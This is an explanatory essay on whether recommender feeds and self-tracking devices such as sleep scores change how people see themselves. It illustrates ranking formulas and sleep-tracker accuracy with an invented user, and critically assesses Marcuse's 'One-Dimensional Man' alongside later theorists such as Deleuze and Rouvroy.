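# Can recommender systems and self-tracking change how people see themselves? The evidence, and the flattening critique since Marcuse

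## How feeds and trackers describe a person, and what self-conception is

A recommender system is software that uses predictions about a user to select and order items for them. Recommender systems arrange the videos on TikTok, the posts on Instagram and X, and the films on Netflix. Self-tracking, or self-quantification, means recording one's own body, activity, sleep or mood as numbers, usually with a watch, a ring or a phone app. Both can give people a description of themselves that they did not write. Since the philosopher Herbert Marcuse published *One-Dimensional Man* in 1964, critics have argued that technologies which cater to people's wants also narrow what people can want and how they understand themselves. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have since tested parts of that claim.

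One morning, an invented user named Ines sees a sleep score of 75 out of 100 on her watch, labeled "OK". She then opens a video app, where four of the first ten videos are about running and three are about anxiety. The score explicitly rates one night's sleep, while the feed makes no statement about Ines. She may still infer from the feed that the app has classified her as a runner and an anxious person. A message that people infer about themselves from what a system shows them is an implied social label. How much Ines should believe the score or the label depends on how each system works.

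### From a pool of videos to a feed

Companies mostly keep their ranking code private. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs their common four-stage design from company posts, employees' papers, journalism and leaked documents.

In moderation, the first stage, automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules or flag them to be ranked lower. Candidate generation then cuts what may be millions of items to about 500 that might interest this user, using a model fast enough to run over the whole pool. In ranking, a larger model estimates how likely the user is to like, share or comment on each candidate, and a formula combines those estimates into one score. Re-ranking then adjusts the order so that the items work together as a set. TikTok, for example, replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar, such as those with the same sound.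 According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), platforms have a commercial reason to re-rank, because a monotonous feed may hold attention today but spoil the experience over the longer term.

The scoring formula matters most for Ines, because it settles what she sees first. Thorburn and colleagues offered a simplified version, which Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on authenticity, reproduces. "Pr" means the predicted probability, and dwell time is the time a user spends looking at an item:

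Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Suppose two videos reach the ranking stage for Ines. One is a physiotherapist's plan for a first ten-kilometre run. The other is titled "Five signs your anxiety is running your life". The probabilities below are invented, and dwell time is in minutes.

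| Term | Weight | Running plan: prediction | Running plan: points | Anxiety video: prediction | Anxiety video: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Dwell time | 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.70 | 2.80 |
| Fake account | −6 | 0.01 | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| Low-quality news | −7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
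| Clickbait | −10 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0.15 | −1.50 |
| **Total** | | | **2.30** | | **2.38** |

The anxiety video ranks first, although Ines is twice as likely to like the running plan. If the platform raised the clickbait penalty from 10 to 12, the running plan would come first, with a total of 2.26 to the video's 2.08, though nothing about Ines would have changed. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities, which are forecasts of what a user will do, from the weights, which are the platform's judgement of what each action is worth. In the code that X published in 2023, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. In August 2026, X published new weights that cut the reply to 5.0.

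Critics use "engagement optimisation" to mean ranking by predicted clicks, viewing time, likes or shares. Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform ranks by these alone, and their formula includes three penalty terms to represent the other factors. Outsiders can rarely check how much weight each factor gets. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) followed a single reply through X's 2025 code. The code gathers some 1,700 candidates and drops anything older than 48 hours. An external model then predicts 15 kinds of engagement, and two multipliers, one for being a reply and one for having an author who is a stranger to the viewer, together cut the reply's score to 0.5625 of its original value. Those multipliers are defaults that X can override. The released code sets all 30 ranking weights to zero and omits the values X uses.

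When Ines watches the anxiety video, her viewing becomes data for TikTok, which lists the videos a user watched, finished, liked or skipped among its inputs. It also uses other users' activity. If another user engaged with two of the same videos as Ines, the system may predict that she will engage with a third that this user chose. Later predictions therefore depend partly on what earlier rankings showed her. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes a person's behaviour, and that behaviour becomes the system's next input.

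None of these steps requires a record labelled "anxious". Ines supplies that word herself when she concludes that the app has classified her as anxious. X's code sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities by their connections, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that explains what any community means. Brown reports that Black Netflix users complained in 2018 that the service seemed to be recommending films to them by race. Netflix answered that it does not ask for users' race. A pattern in viewing data can correspond to a social category without anyone having named the category, or to something no one has a word for.

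At least one large platform now shows users labels that its feed previously only implied. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced a page where users can read an AI-written summary of the topics that shape their recommendations. Since June 2026 the feature has covered the whole app, and some posts carry a label such as "From Running". Users can edit the list of topics or share it with their followers. The labels still name subjects rather than the user's traits.

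### From a wrist to a sleep score

A tracker works in fewer steps, and Ines's 75 went through all of them. The first is the sensor reading. The accelerometer in her watch registers movement along three axes, including the slight motion of her wrist as she breathes.

Software then estimates sleep from motion, because a watch can't record brain waves. The reference method, polysomnography, records brain waves, heart activity, breathing and movement overnight, and an expert scores the recording by eye. According to Apple (2025), its software assigns each 30-second window to one of four states: awake, REM sleep, deep sleep, or "core" sleep, Apple's name for the lighter stages. On 299 nights from 166 people whose data was not used to develop the software, the 2022 version correctly labelled a median of 97.9 percent of sleep but only 75 percent of wakefulness. If Ines lay awake for an hour, the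 watch would typically record fifteen minutes of it as sleep.

Apple reported an average kappa of 0.63 across the four states. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect agreement. Other tests found lower values. *A performance validation of six commercial wrist-worn wearable sleep-tracking devices* reported 0.53 for the Apple Watch Series 8, the best of the six, and 0.21 for the weakest device. Human scorers agree with one another at about 0.75. *A guide to consumer-grade wearables in cardiovascular clinical care and population health* describes a 2023 comparison in which the Apple Watch 8 scored between 0.2 and 0.4. The figures come from different groups of sleepers, but all of them are low enough that Ines could be right when her watch disagrees with her.

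Scoring is the third step, and it differs in kind from the first two. Apple awards up to 50 points for the length of sleep, 30 for a consistent bedtime over the last 13 nights and 20 for few interruptions. Say that Ines went to bed late on Saturday and earned 38, 20 and 17, a total of 75. If she had gone to bed at her usual hour and slept as long and as soundly, she might have earned 28 for consistency and a total of 83. Someone else could weight the three parts differently without making a factual mistake.

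The target is the line between a good number and a poor one. Apple originally labelled a sleep score of 75 "High". According to MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 and watchOS 26.2 Update Sleep Score Ranges* (2025), Apple then raised the start of "High" from 70 to 81, which made 75 "OK", to match more closely how people feel after a restless night. 9to5Mac reported that the calculation stayed the same, and Apple renamed the top band from "Excellent" to "Very High" because the old word sounded too much like a verdict on quality. Google labels a 75 "Fair", while Oura, which makes a sensor ring, counts it as good. The three companies calculate their scores differently, so a 75 from one isn't equivalent to a 75 from another, but the labels still give users different ideas of how satisfied to be with their sleep.

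Estimation and target-setting can both mislead Ines, but they call for different remedies. A laboratory recording could show that the watch missed fifteen minutes of wakefulness, but not that "High" should begin at 81. In *Making Sense of Wearables Data*, Altini distinguishes what a sensor measures directly from what software estimates, and both from "made-up scores" for things like readiness or sleep quality, which can't be checked against any objective reference.

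The last step is the notification. Apple's score appears after the user wakes, so Ines may read it before she has asked herself how she feels. If she responds by going to bed two hours earlier tonight, she may at first lose points for consistency. Her response then becomes the tracker's next input, as a user's response does in the feed.

### What counts as a change in self-conception

Self-conception, or self-concept, is a person's beliefs about who they are, including their traits, abilities, roles and values. Researchers use the word "self" more loosely. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, defines the self at its broadest as "an individual's internal concept of who they are", then identifies six overlapping ways the papers treat it. Some study people's sense of their own abilities, and others their values or the life stories they tell. Forty-eight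 treat the self as a performance, defined by what people reveal to others.

The last of these, self-presentation, can change while self-conception stays the same. Ines might share her Instagram topics with her followers because running looks admirable, without thinking of herself as a runner. Behaviour and preference can also change without a change in self-conception. She may go to bed earlier for a month, or come to enjoy running videos more than cookery ones, and still give the same answer if a friend asks what sort of person she is. Her self-conception changes when she starts to believe "I am an anxious person" or "I am a bad sleeper", whether or not she says so or acts on it.

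Researchers can use viewing logs to show that a feed changed what people watched, but to show that it changed who those people think they are, they have to measure people's beliefs about themselves, by asking them or in some other way, and compare the results with those of similar people who saw something else. Participants may still answer to please the experimenter, so a belief that lasts for weeks and appears in other settings is better evidence than one that appears a minute after viewing.

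### Three routes from a screen to a belief about oneself

Psychologists and philosophers described ways such a change could happen long before anyone owned a smartwatch. In the 1960s and 1970s, the social psychologist Daryl Bem proposed that people often learn their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do and in what circumstances. They do this most when their inner signals are weak or ambiguous. Ines, unsure whether she is anxious, notices that she keeps watching videos about anxiety and concludes that she is. But in Bem's theory, behaviour under pressure or for payment reveals little about a person's attitudes. For the same reason, Ines should give her viewing less weight if she knows how the formula pushed those videos to the top of her feed. Her step count is better evidence by this reasoning, because the steps are her own.

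Labelling works through other people's opinions. The sociologist Charles Horton Cooley wrote in 1902 that people form a "looking-glass self" by imagining how they appear to others, and later sociologists studied how labels such as "delinquent" stick to people. In a 1975 experiment by Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen, schoolchildren whose teachers repeatedly told them they were tidy littered less than children whose teachers urged them to be tidy. The experiment measured littering, so it is only indirect evidence of what the children believed about themselves. For a feed to work like this, Ines has to treat it as a view of her in particular. If she thinks everyone in her city is getting the same anxiety videos, they give her no label to adopt. An experimenter can test for this effect by showing everyone the same item and varying only what they believe about why it appeared.

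The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for cases where people change in response to being classified, and their change then forces a revision of the classification. His best-known example was multiple personality disorder. Patients came to show the features that clinicians expected, and clinicians expanded the description to fit what they now saw. A tracker could begin such a loop if enough "poor sleepers" worried about their scores and slept differently, leading the company to redraw the category. Apple's new bands show only that a company will revise a classification to suit its users' feelings. Establishing a full loop would also require evidence that the old bands had changed the sleepers. A feedback loop in the engineer's sense is weaker still, since it can run on clicks for years without changing how anyone sees themselves.

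### Wanting to want something else

Suppose none of this happens, and Ines spends an hour on videos that she wishes she had not watched. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's terms describe her complaint. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to keep scrolling. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want to scroll. Frankfurt's central example is an unwilling addict, who craves a drug but does not want to act on the craving. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire that is his own but that he did not want to act on.

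Recommenders have trouble with second-order desires because they learn mostly from behaviour. Brown imagines a user who skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. The log records the same twelve seconds whatever the reason. The user may like such videos and want more of them. The video may have caught the user's eye even though they think the whole genre is a waste of time, or would rather see a third kind that was not on offer. The user may also have hated it, or looked up to answer a spouse and not watched at all.

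Another remedy, besides asking people what they want, is to let them bind themselves. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who offered participants limits on screen time that they could not easily override. With no reward for doing so, 78 percent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. This is good evidence that many people want to want their phones less, but it doesn't show whether the phones had changed their idea of who they are. Ines can lose an hour to scrolling every night against her own wishes and still have a stable picture of herself, which includes the fact that she scrolls too much. User agency, a person's practical ability to change what a system shows them and to act on aims they endorse, is therefore a separate question from self-conception, though a person who lacks that ability for long enough may start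 to draw conclusions about themselves.

### Three claims inside "flattening"

Critics often say that feeds and scores flatten people. The word covers three claims, and evidence for one can be evidence against another.

**Narrowing within a person** means that one person's range of interests, or of ways of describing themselves, shrinks. If Ines watched videos on ten subjects in January and on three in June, her viewing has narrowed. Her self-conception has narrowed only if she also describes herself in fewer terms, for example if her answer to "Who am I?" has shrunk to running and anxiety. A stable or growing range would count against the claim that feeds narrow people, and so would an equal decline among people with no personalised feed, since interests also narrow with age, work and children.

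**Convergence between people** means that people become more alike. For example, Ines and a neighbour each follow ten subjects, two of them in common. If a year later each follows three and none overlap, both have narrowed and they have moved apart. If both instead add the same five popular subjects to their old ones, they have converged even though their ranges have grown. Evidence for convergence would be a rising overlap in what people view, or in how they describe themselves, that exceeds the overlap among people outside the system. Separate niches moving further apart would be evidence against it, even if each niche is dull.

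**Loss of independent standards** means that a person comes to judge their life only by the standard the system measures or rewards. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a closely related process, "value capture", in which a person takes on a simplified and usually numerical version of their values from outside. The most useful evidence comes from cases where the measurement conflicts with the person's own experience. Suppose Ines wakes rested, sees a sleep score of 58, and decides either that she slept badly after all or that the watch is wrong. Deferring to the watch once is weak evidence, because a watch is sometimes right about a night that its wearer has forgotten. The evidence would be stronger if she deferred to readings that an experimenter had falsified, kept doing so after repeated conflicts with how she felt, and could no longer say what a good night was without the number.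 She has not lost her independent standards if she overrules the score when it conflicts with her experience, or if she uses it for a purpose she had before she bought the watch and drops it when it stops helping, even if she checks it every morning.

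## Marcuse's argument in One-Dimensional Man, and the objections to it

Marcuse (1964), in *One-Dimensional Man*, argued that people in rich industrial countries were losing any standard for judging their own way of life, and that comfort was much of the cause. He called the result a "comfortable, smooth, reasonable, democratic unfreedom". He was writing about cars, television and factory work, decades before personalised feeds and sleep scores. Later writers have applied the book to digital platforms, but its best-known critics were responding to it by the end of the 1960s.

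Marcuse (1898–1979) was a German philosopher who studied under Martin Heidegger, joined the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt as the Nazis came to power, and followed it into exile. Its members, known as the Frankfurt School, wanted to explain why the working class in prosperous countries had accepted capitalism instead of overthrowing it. According to Douglas Kellner's introduction to the 1991 edition of One-Dimensional Man, Marcuse was eager to write a large philosophical work with the Institute's director, Max Horkheimer. Instead, he went to Washington to work for the government during the war, and Theodor Adorno became Horkheimer's co-author.

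Adorno and Horkheimer's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947) is the forerunner of Marcuse's book, although Marcuse had described a "mechanics of conformity" as early as 1941. In a chapter on the "culture industry", they argued that film studios, radio networks and magazines made culture the way factories make cars, varying the surface of a standard design. In their account, market researchers sorted the public into types and companies made something for each type, so people felt they were choosing when they picked the product intended for them. Marcuse extended the argument beyond entertainment to work, language, sex and human needs.

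### The argument in order

Marcuse returned to his main points again and again without setting them out as a proof. As premises and a conclusion, they run like this:

1. Society shapes human needs. Beyond biological survival, people come to need what the institutions around them make desirable.
2. Some of these needs are false. Particular social interests impose them on people to keep them down, and they perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice", even when satisfying them feels good.
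3. Advanced industrial society could meet everyone's vital needs with far less labour than it demands.
4. It uses much of its productivity to create false needs and satisfy them.
5. The satisfaction is real, and people who enjoy it identify with the society that provides it.
6. They also judge that society by its own measures of efficiency and output, so opposition looks irrational to them, or shrinks into a request that the society can grant.

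Marcuse concludes that people lose the ability to want, or even imagine, a fundamentally different life, and that their society can prevent such a change with little force.

Marcuse counts as false most of the prevailing needs to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest. For him, only food, clothing and housing, at the level a society can provide, have an unqualified claim to satisfaction. He differs from Frankfurt in holding that a person's wholehearted approval does not make a need true. Suppose Ines enjoys her hour of videos and is glad to be someone who enjoys them. By Frankfurt's test, she has no inner conflict. Marcuse would still ask who gave her the need and what it keeps her from noticing. If she regretted the hour, she would at least have a basis for objecting to it.

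Marcuse uses "technological rationality" to mean reasoning about how efficiently a means reaches an end, without examining the end. It becomes a form of control when people take it for the whole of reason. A factory that produces more at lower cost then looks reasonable whatever it produces, and anyone who refuses to go along looks neurotic. Marcuse thought automation could reduce necessary work to a small part of life, and he did not object to machines as such, but he also held that the technical basis of society would have to change along with its politics. The essay collection *Marcuse* (Bokina and Lukes, 1994) includes the philosopher of technology Andrew Feenberg among the writers who stress this more hopeful side.

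Marcuse argued that comfort absorbs opposition by giving people at the bottom the same satisfactions as people at the top. His examples are a worker who watches the same television programme as his boss and a typist as attractively made up as her employer's daughter. He thought the worker and the typist had come to share the needs that kept the existing order in place, but he denied that classes were disappearing. He used "flattening out" for the fading contrast between what exists and what could exist. This sense of flattening is closest to a loss of independent standards, with some convergence between people. Narrowing within a person hardly matters to the argument, because Marcuse denied that the range of choice measures freedom. On his view, Ines would not be freer just because her feed offered forty subjects instead of ten.

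Marcuse also applied his theory to sex and art. Sublimation, in Freud's sense, redirects a forbidden desire into something society admires, such as a poem. Marcuse valued it because the poem preserves a record of what its author had to give up. He argued that when society allows direct satisfaction instead, people stop feeling what they lack and become easier to govern. He called this repressive desublimation. In Flaubert's novel, Madame Bovary dies of longings that have no place in her town. Marcuse remarked that her anxiety was fatal because there was no psychoanalyst, and that modern society had "solved" her problem by suppressing it. He saw something similar in the use of Bach as background music in the kitchen. He conceded that more people heard classical music, but thought it no longer made daily life seem inadequate.

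Marcuse's evidence for repressive desublimation was mostly literary. He contrasted Racine, Baudelaire and Tolstoy with *Lolita* and *A Streetcar Named Desire*, and added some observations about glamorous office staff. The comparison may show how writers treated sex, but it can't show whether their readers became less willing to protest, which Marcuse didn't investigate. The theory also relies on Freud's idea of a stock of instinctual energy, which no one has found a way to measure.

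### Finding one's soul in a car

Marcuse wrote that people "recognize themselves in their commodities" and find their soul in their car, hi-fi set and kitchen equipment. This is his most direct claim about self-conception, and he thought psychoanalysis lacked the right word for it. The usual word, introjection, means taking in something from outside and making it part of the self, as when a child takes in her parents' rules and later hears them as her own conscience.

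Introjection, the taking in of outside demands, requires an inner life that is distinct from those demands and sometimes hostile to them. A person with such an inner life can adopt a rule and still quarrel with it for years. Marcuse believed that mass production, mass media and industrial psychology had eroded this private space, and that outside groups and the media had taken over much of the family's role in forming a child. He therefore replaced introjection with "mimesis", an immediate identification with society in which people no longer compare what it offers with something of their own.

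Ines could take in a sleep score through introjection or mimesis. In introjection, she wakes feeling rested, sees a score of 58, disputes it for a week, and slowly comes to scold herself for late nights. She could describe that disagreement afterwards. In mimesis, she has no opinion of her own about how she slept, so she accepts the 58. Mimesis resembles Bem's account of people with weak inner signals, but Bem was describing a condition that comes and goes, while Marcuse thought that industrial society had weakened those signals in nearly everyone.

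A person who reports no conflict might have no inner standard, or might simply agree. A man who loves his car and thinks of himself as a driver, for example, may have considered the matter carefully. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to know what he thought beforehand, or give him a false judgement and see whether he objected. Marcuse reported no such test, and some of his own observations count against his argument. In his chapter on language, he admired slang such as "boob tube" and "head-shrinker" for defying official culture. He also wrote that people often act on political and commercial formulas they don't believe or don't care about. Someone who acts on a slogan without believing it has kept some distance from it, so her idea of herself may be intact even though her behaviour has changed.

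Marcuse also noticed an early form of personalisation. Businesses and newspapers spoke of "your" drugstore and "your" congressman, and presented standard goods as if made especially for each customer. He thought it made little difference whether people believed this. He took the success of such language to show that it helped people identify with the functions they performed. On the looking-glass theory, the effect depends on belief, so an experiment that varies only what people believe about why they see an item would also test Marcuse's view.

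### Worker B's complaint

Marcuse's attack on technological rationality includes an attack on operationalism, a theory of meaning that the physicist P. W. Bridgman had defended. It holds that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to apply it, so the concept of length consists of the procedures for measuring length. Marcuse accepted such definitions for specific technical purposes. He objected to their spread into the study of society, where researchers dropped or rewrote any idea that they could not turn into an operation.

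His main example comes from the Hawthorne Works, a Western Electric factory near Chicago. F. J. Roethlisberger and William Dickson's *Management and the Worker* describes how researchers interviewed workers there about their complaints. As Marcuse retells it, the researchers found many of the complaints too vague to use, such as "The washrooms are unsanitary." The researchers turned this one into a statement that on a certain occasion a worker had found dirt in a washbowl. The company then campaigned against littering and spitting, and put an attendant in the washrooms.

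A man identified only as B said that the piece rates on his job were too low. In the interview, he said that his wife was in hospital and that he was worried about the doctor's bills. The researchers concluded that he was really complaining that his present earnings did not cover his obligations because of his wife's illness.

The new sentence may be true, but it is about something different. B had spoken of the rates for a job that other men also did, and Marcuse condenses the complaint to "wages are too low". This doesn't specify for whom, so anyone on the same wages can take up the complaint. The translated sentence concerns one man in one bad month, so the company can resolve it by settling B's bills without changing anybody's pay. B stops being one of many wage-earners and becomes a hardship case. Marcuse asks, "What is wrong with it?" and answers, "Nothing." The washrooms were cleaner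 and B may have got help. But he objects that the procedure leaves no way to ask whether wages are too low.

Marcuse set aside whether wages at Hawthorne were actually too low. He admitted that B might have been thinking only of his own trouble, but held that B's words still had a general meaning. That is a reasonable claim about the sentence but hard to accept as a claim about B. Marcuse also predicted that once B's bills were paid, B would agree that wages in general were not too low. Anyone could have checked this by asking B again and by asking workers with no sick relatives, but Marcuse cited no such check.

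The example also doesn't show that measuring complaints must mean losing the general one. A researcher could have compared Hawthorne's piece rates with rates elsewhere, or with the cost of keeping a family, and either comparison would have been operational. The general complaint was lost because the researchers chose to treat each complaint as a fact about the person who made it. A sleep tracker makes it easy to do the same. Ines may feel that the working hours at her office leave nobody there enough time to sleep, but her watch can only show that she lost ten points for an irregular bedtime.

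Marcuse's second example is a study by the sociologist Morris Janowitz and the political scientist Dwaine Marvick, who asked whether the American election of 1952 had been a process of genuine consent. They rejected as unrealistic the old idea that voters instruct their representatives, and defined a democratic election by vigorous competition between parties. Marcuse thought their criteria described American elections fairly accurately because they had taken them from the system they were judging. They therefore could not ask whether manipulation had produced the consent itself. Companies that judge a feed by engagement are open to the same criticism.

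### Who may call a need false

Alasdair MacIntyre, a philosopher with a Marxist past, attacked the theory in The New York Review of Books in October 1969, and at greater length in a short book the following year. He argued that if most people's felt needs are false, then most people cannot voice their true ones, and a minority that includes Marcuse must do it for them. He found this elitism implicit in *One-Dimensional Man* and explicit in Marcuse's *An Essay on Liberation* (1969). He objected that it turned the majority into material for others to mould, and wrote that "one cannot liberate people from above."

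Marcuse anticipated the objection. He wrote that individuals must ultimately decide for themselves which needs are true, but only "if and when they are free to give their own answer". He argued that while others manipulate them, their answer is not their own. He also called any tribunal that would decide for them reprehensible.

The reply answers half of the objection. In the 1964 book, Marcuse gave no one the authority to overrule other people's wants. MacIntyre had a stronger case against the later essay "Repressive Tolerance", which he read as giving an enlightened minority the right to suppress harmful opinions. But the reply does not explain how Marcuse could already know that most needs for fun and relaxation were false. On a charitable reading, he was predicting what people would say if they were free. That prediction can be tested only if freedom is defined without assuming what free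 people would say. If people count as free only once they have given up television and advertised goods, the prediction can never fail.

Marcuse offered one more independent standard, the optimal development of all individuals with the resources available, and he called those resources calculable. A government can calculate how many people it could house, but someone has to decide what people ought to develop into before it can calculate their optimal development. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh called the underlying moral theory "somewhat tentative and inchoate", which seems fair.

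The reply works better on a smaller scale. Researchers can specify in advance what a free answer requires, such as time to reflect, something else to do, and knowledge of how the want arose, and then let the person decide. Ines might learn why the anxiety videos ranked first, go a month without them, and find that she doesn't miss them, or that she wants them back. Either way, she has judged the need for herself. But this approach makes freedom a matter of degree, whereas Marcuse usually wrote as if people either had it or lacked it. A month's break also can't reveal much about needs she shares with everyone she knows.

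### Protest, and whether anything could refute the theory

MacIntyre held that rational people state their beliefs in a way that makes clear what evidence would count against them. *One-Dimensional Man* does badly by that standard. Marcuse calls the state of contented people "euphoria in unhappiness", and if they become miserable he can answer that their happiness was always a thin surface over fear and disgust. In his introduction he said he would waver between two contradictory hypotheses. One was that advanced industrial society could contain fundamental change for the foreseeable future, and the other was that forces existed which might break through and "explode the society", so either outcome would fit one of them. He also asked whether the absence of any group working for fundamental change refuted his theory, and replied that the need for change was as pressing as ever. That may be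 a sound moral judgement, but it doesn't show that anybody felt the need.

In his 1970 book, MacIntyre asked how Marcuse had escaped the indoctrination that affected everyone else. Kellner's reading suggests an answer. Kellner notes that Marcuse rarely if ever used the noun "one-dimensionality" and spoke instead of one-dimensional thought or a one-dimensional society, always in contrast to something better. If one-dimensional thought and society are tendencies, some people will have resisted them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Herbert Marcuse* describes his lifelong search for places where critical consciousness survived, above all in art and literature. Memory was another such place, as Marcuse thought remembering could briefly break the power of present facts.

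This exempts Marcuse, but it also exempts many other people, since factory workers have memories too and some of them read novels. Marcuse needed to give a reason to think that the majority had lost what he had kept, and MacIntyre denied that they had. Most people in advanced societies, MacIntyre wrote, were often confused, unhappy and aware of their lack of power, but also hopeful, critical and able to grasp immediate chances of happiness. Both men described the majority confidently, but neither gave survey evidence on this point.

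The book's popularity was some evidence against Marcuse's claim that the mobilisation of the media made it technically impossible to communicate ideas that went beyond the established order. Thousands of students read it, and Jacobin's *What Herbert Marcuse Got Right — and Wrong* (2021) recounts that Students for a Democratic Society put it on their political education curriculum in 1966, the year the paperback came out. Marcuse did allow that outcasts, the unemployed and persecuted minorities might begin a revolt, though he called this "nothing but a chance". Kellner, who shares much of Marcuse's politics, still concludes that the theory cannot account for the revolts of the 1960s or for the economic crises that followed.

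Near the end of his life, Marcuse told Kellner, "I stick to what I wrote". He cited the backlash of the 1970s: California's tax-cutting Proposition 13, the West German rules that kept radicals out of public employment, and campaigns against abortion and the Equal Rights Amendment. These are good evidence that the established order could defend itself, but poor evidence that it did so through comfort, as he had argued. Barring radicals from jobs is compulsion, and a public that fights over abortion can still disagree. The protests refute the claim that comfort had made opposition unthinkable, but not the weaker claim that societies can absorb a good deal of opposition without changing their basic institutions.

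### Claims about a person and claims about a society

Several of Marcuse's claims are about individual psychology, and a researcher could test them by asking people the right questions at the right times. Others are about an entire economy or political order.

| Claim | Concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People describe who they are through what they own or consume | A person | Open-ended self-descriptions that rarely mention possessions, or that stay the same when possessions change |
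| People adopt an outside judgement without comparing it with their own | A person | People who dispute a false judgement, or can say what they thought before they received it |
| Relief of a private hardship ends a general complaint | A person | Workers who still call wages too low after the company has paid their bills |
| Satisfied people find it harder to imagine a different life | A person | Equally rich and varied alternatives from people whose wants go unmet and people whose wants are met |
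| Society could meet vital needs with far less work | A society | Economic evidence that output would fall below those needs |
| The established order absorbs opposition | A society | Movements that change its basic institutions |
| Most needs for fun and relaxation are false | Both, with a value judgement | No observation alone, until someone specifies what a free answer would be |

An experiment on a feed or a tracker can test only Marcuse's claims about individuals, and his argument offers a way to explain a null result even there. To critics who thought he overrated the media, he replied that the conditioning began long before radio and television, so people came to them already prepared. If he was right, an experiment could find no difference between volunteers who keep an app and volunteers who give it up, even though both groups had lost their independent standards, because both grew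 up in the same society. That result would still count against blaming the app. To test Marcuse's larger claim, researchers would have to compare people who grew up under different social arrangements, and those people would also differ in many other ways.

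## Theories of personal prediction after Marcuse

Marcuse's account of conformity is difficult to apply to recommender systems. In his example, a worker and his boss watched the same television programme, but a worker and boss today might not have one video in common in their feeds. These differences are real, unlike the personal address in "your congressman", which Marcuse treated as a pretence. If mass culture made people conform by offering them all the same satisfactions, a technology that offers each person something different ought to weaken conformity.

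Later critics have tried to explain how people could receive different things and still be flattened. They disagree about what people lose, and most offer more argument than evidence.

### Deleuze and the changing mould

Before the web existed, the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze wrote *Postscript on the Societies of Control* (1990). He thought a newer form of power, which he called control, was replacing the prisons, barracks, schools and factories whose history Michel Foucault had written. Those institutions enclosed people and shaped them as a mould shapes metal. Deleuze compared control to a mould that keeps changing its own shape, and called the process "modulation".

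Deleuze's clearest example is pay. The factory treated its workers as a single body, which made them easier for the boss to watch but also easier for unions to organise. The corporation adjusts each salary separately, through merit pay and contests, which turns colleagues into rivals. It can control them without making them earn the same or behave alike. For Deleuze, then, treating people individually is one way to control them, and a personalised feed fits that account.

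Gilles Deleuze wrote that individuals had become "dividuals", meaning that institutions now divide a person into pieces of data. His friend Félix Guattari had imagined a city where an electronic card opens the barriers to a person's street and home, but may not work on a given day or between certain hours. The computer running the barriers needs no information about the card's owner beyond where the card is and whether it is valid. Cameron Shackell, an information scientist who applies the idea to smartphones, describes a person as "a different dataset to every institution".

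Deleuze comes closest to claiming that people lose independent standards when he remarks that many young people boast of being "motivated" and ask for more training without knowing what they are being made to serve. He cites a few developments as evidence, such as electronic tags for offenders and medicine that singles out people at risk, and calls them "very small examples". He also denies that machines determine the kind of society that uses them.

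But he was describing how institutions handle people, not how people think of themselves. Ines's bank, employer and video app may each hold a different fragment of her while she still thinks of herself as one person. Some of his historical claims were also premature. He wrote that everyone knew prisons were finished, but the number of people in American state and federal prisons roughly doubled over the next two decades.

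### Profiles that leave the person out

The Belgian philosophers Antoinette Rouvroy and Thomas Berns developed Deleuze's idea for the age of big data. *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation* (2013) describes a way of governing people in three stages. Organisations first collect data by default, mostly traces that people leave without meaning to tell anyone anything. Software then searches the data for correlations, with no hypothesis to test. Finally, organisations use the resulting profiles to change a person's surroundings, such as the offers on a screen, before the person acts.

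Rouvroy and Berns argue that people have less ground to object to a personal profile than to older statistics. Older statistics compared people with an average, and anyone could object that they were not the average man, but a profile built from enough correlations can include even what is most unusual about a person. They regard personalisation as a very fine division of the market, in which sellers adapt people's desires to the offer more than the reverse.

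They illustrate this with a flight from Brussels to Pisa. A traveller sees a fare of €180, finds nothing cheaper elsewhere and returns half an hour later, when the price has risen by €50. On another computer, the fare is still €180. The airline's website has classified the traveller as captive and raised the price to prompt a hasty purchase, without anyone asking the traveller to think about anything.

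Rouvroy and Berns argue that profiling works with data smaller than a person, such as a click, and patterns larger than a person, and that it "circumvents and avoids reflexive human subjects". A priest who hears a confession asks people to describe themselves, and a law is written for people who could disobey it. Both give people an opportunity to work out who they are and to protest. Profiling gives them no such opportunity, so their independent standards weaken for lack of use. Rouvroy and Berns consider it too simple to say that the self is disappearing, and observe that social networks may even produce "hyper-subjects" obsessed with constructing a self.

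The evidence is thin because the story doesn't name the airline or describe repeated trials, and fares also change as seats sell. In a companion chapter, *The end(s) of critique* (2013), Rouvroy wrote that whether the predictions work is "not really crucial" to her inquiry. This is defensible for part of the argument. A border agency can detain someone because of a worthless profile, and officials who trust a profile may stop using their own judgement even if the profile is wrong. But Rouvroy and Berns also held that algorithmic government creates desires and gets people to act before they have formed any of their own. That can happen only if algorithmic government works, so they needed to show its influence but assumed it instead.

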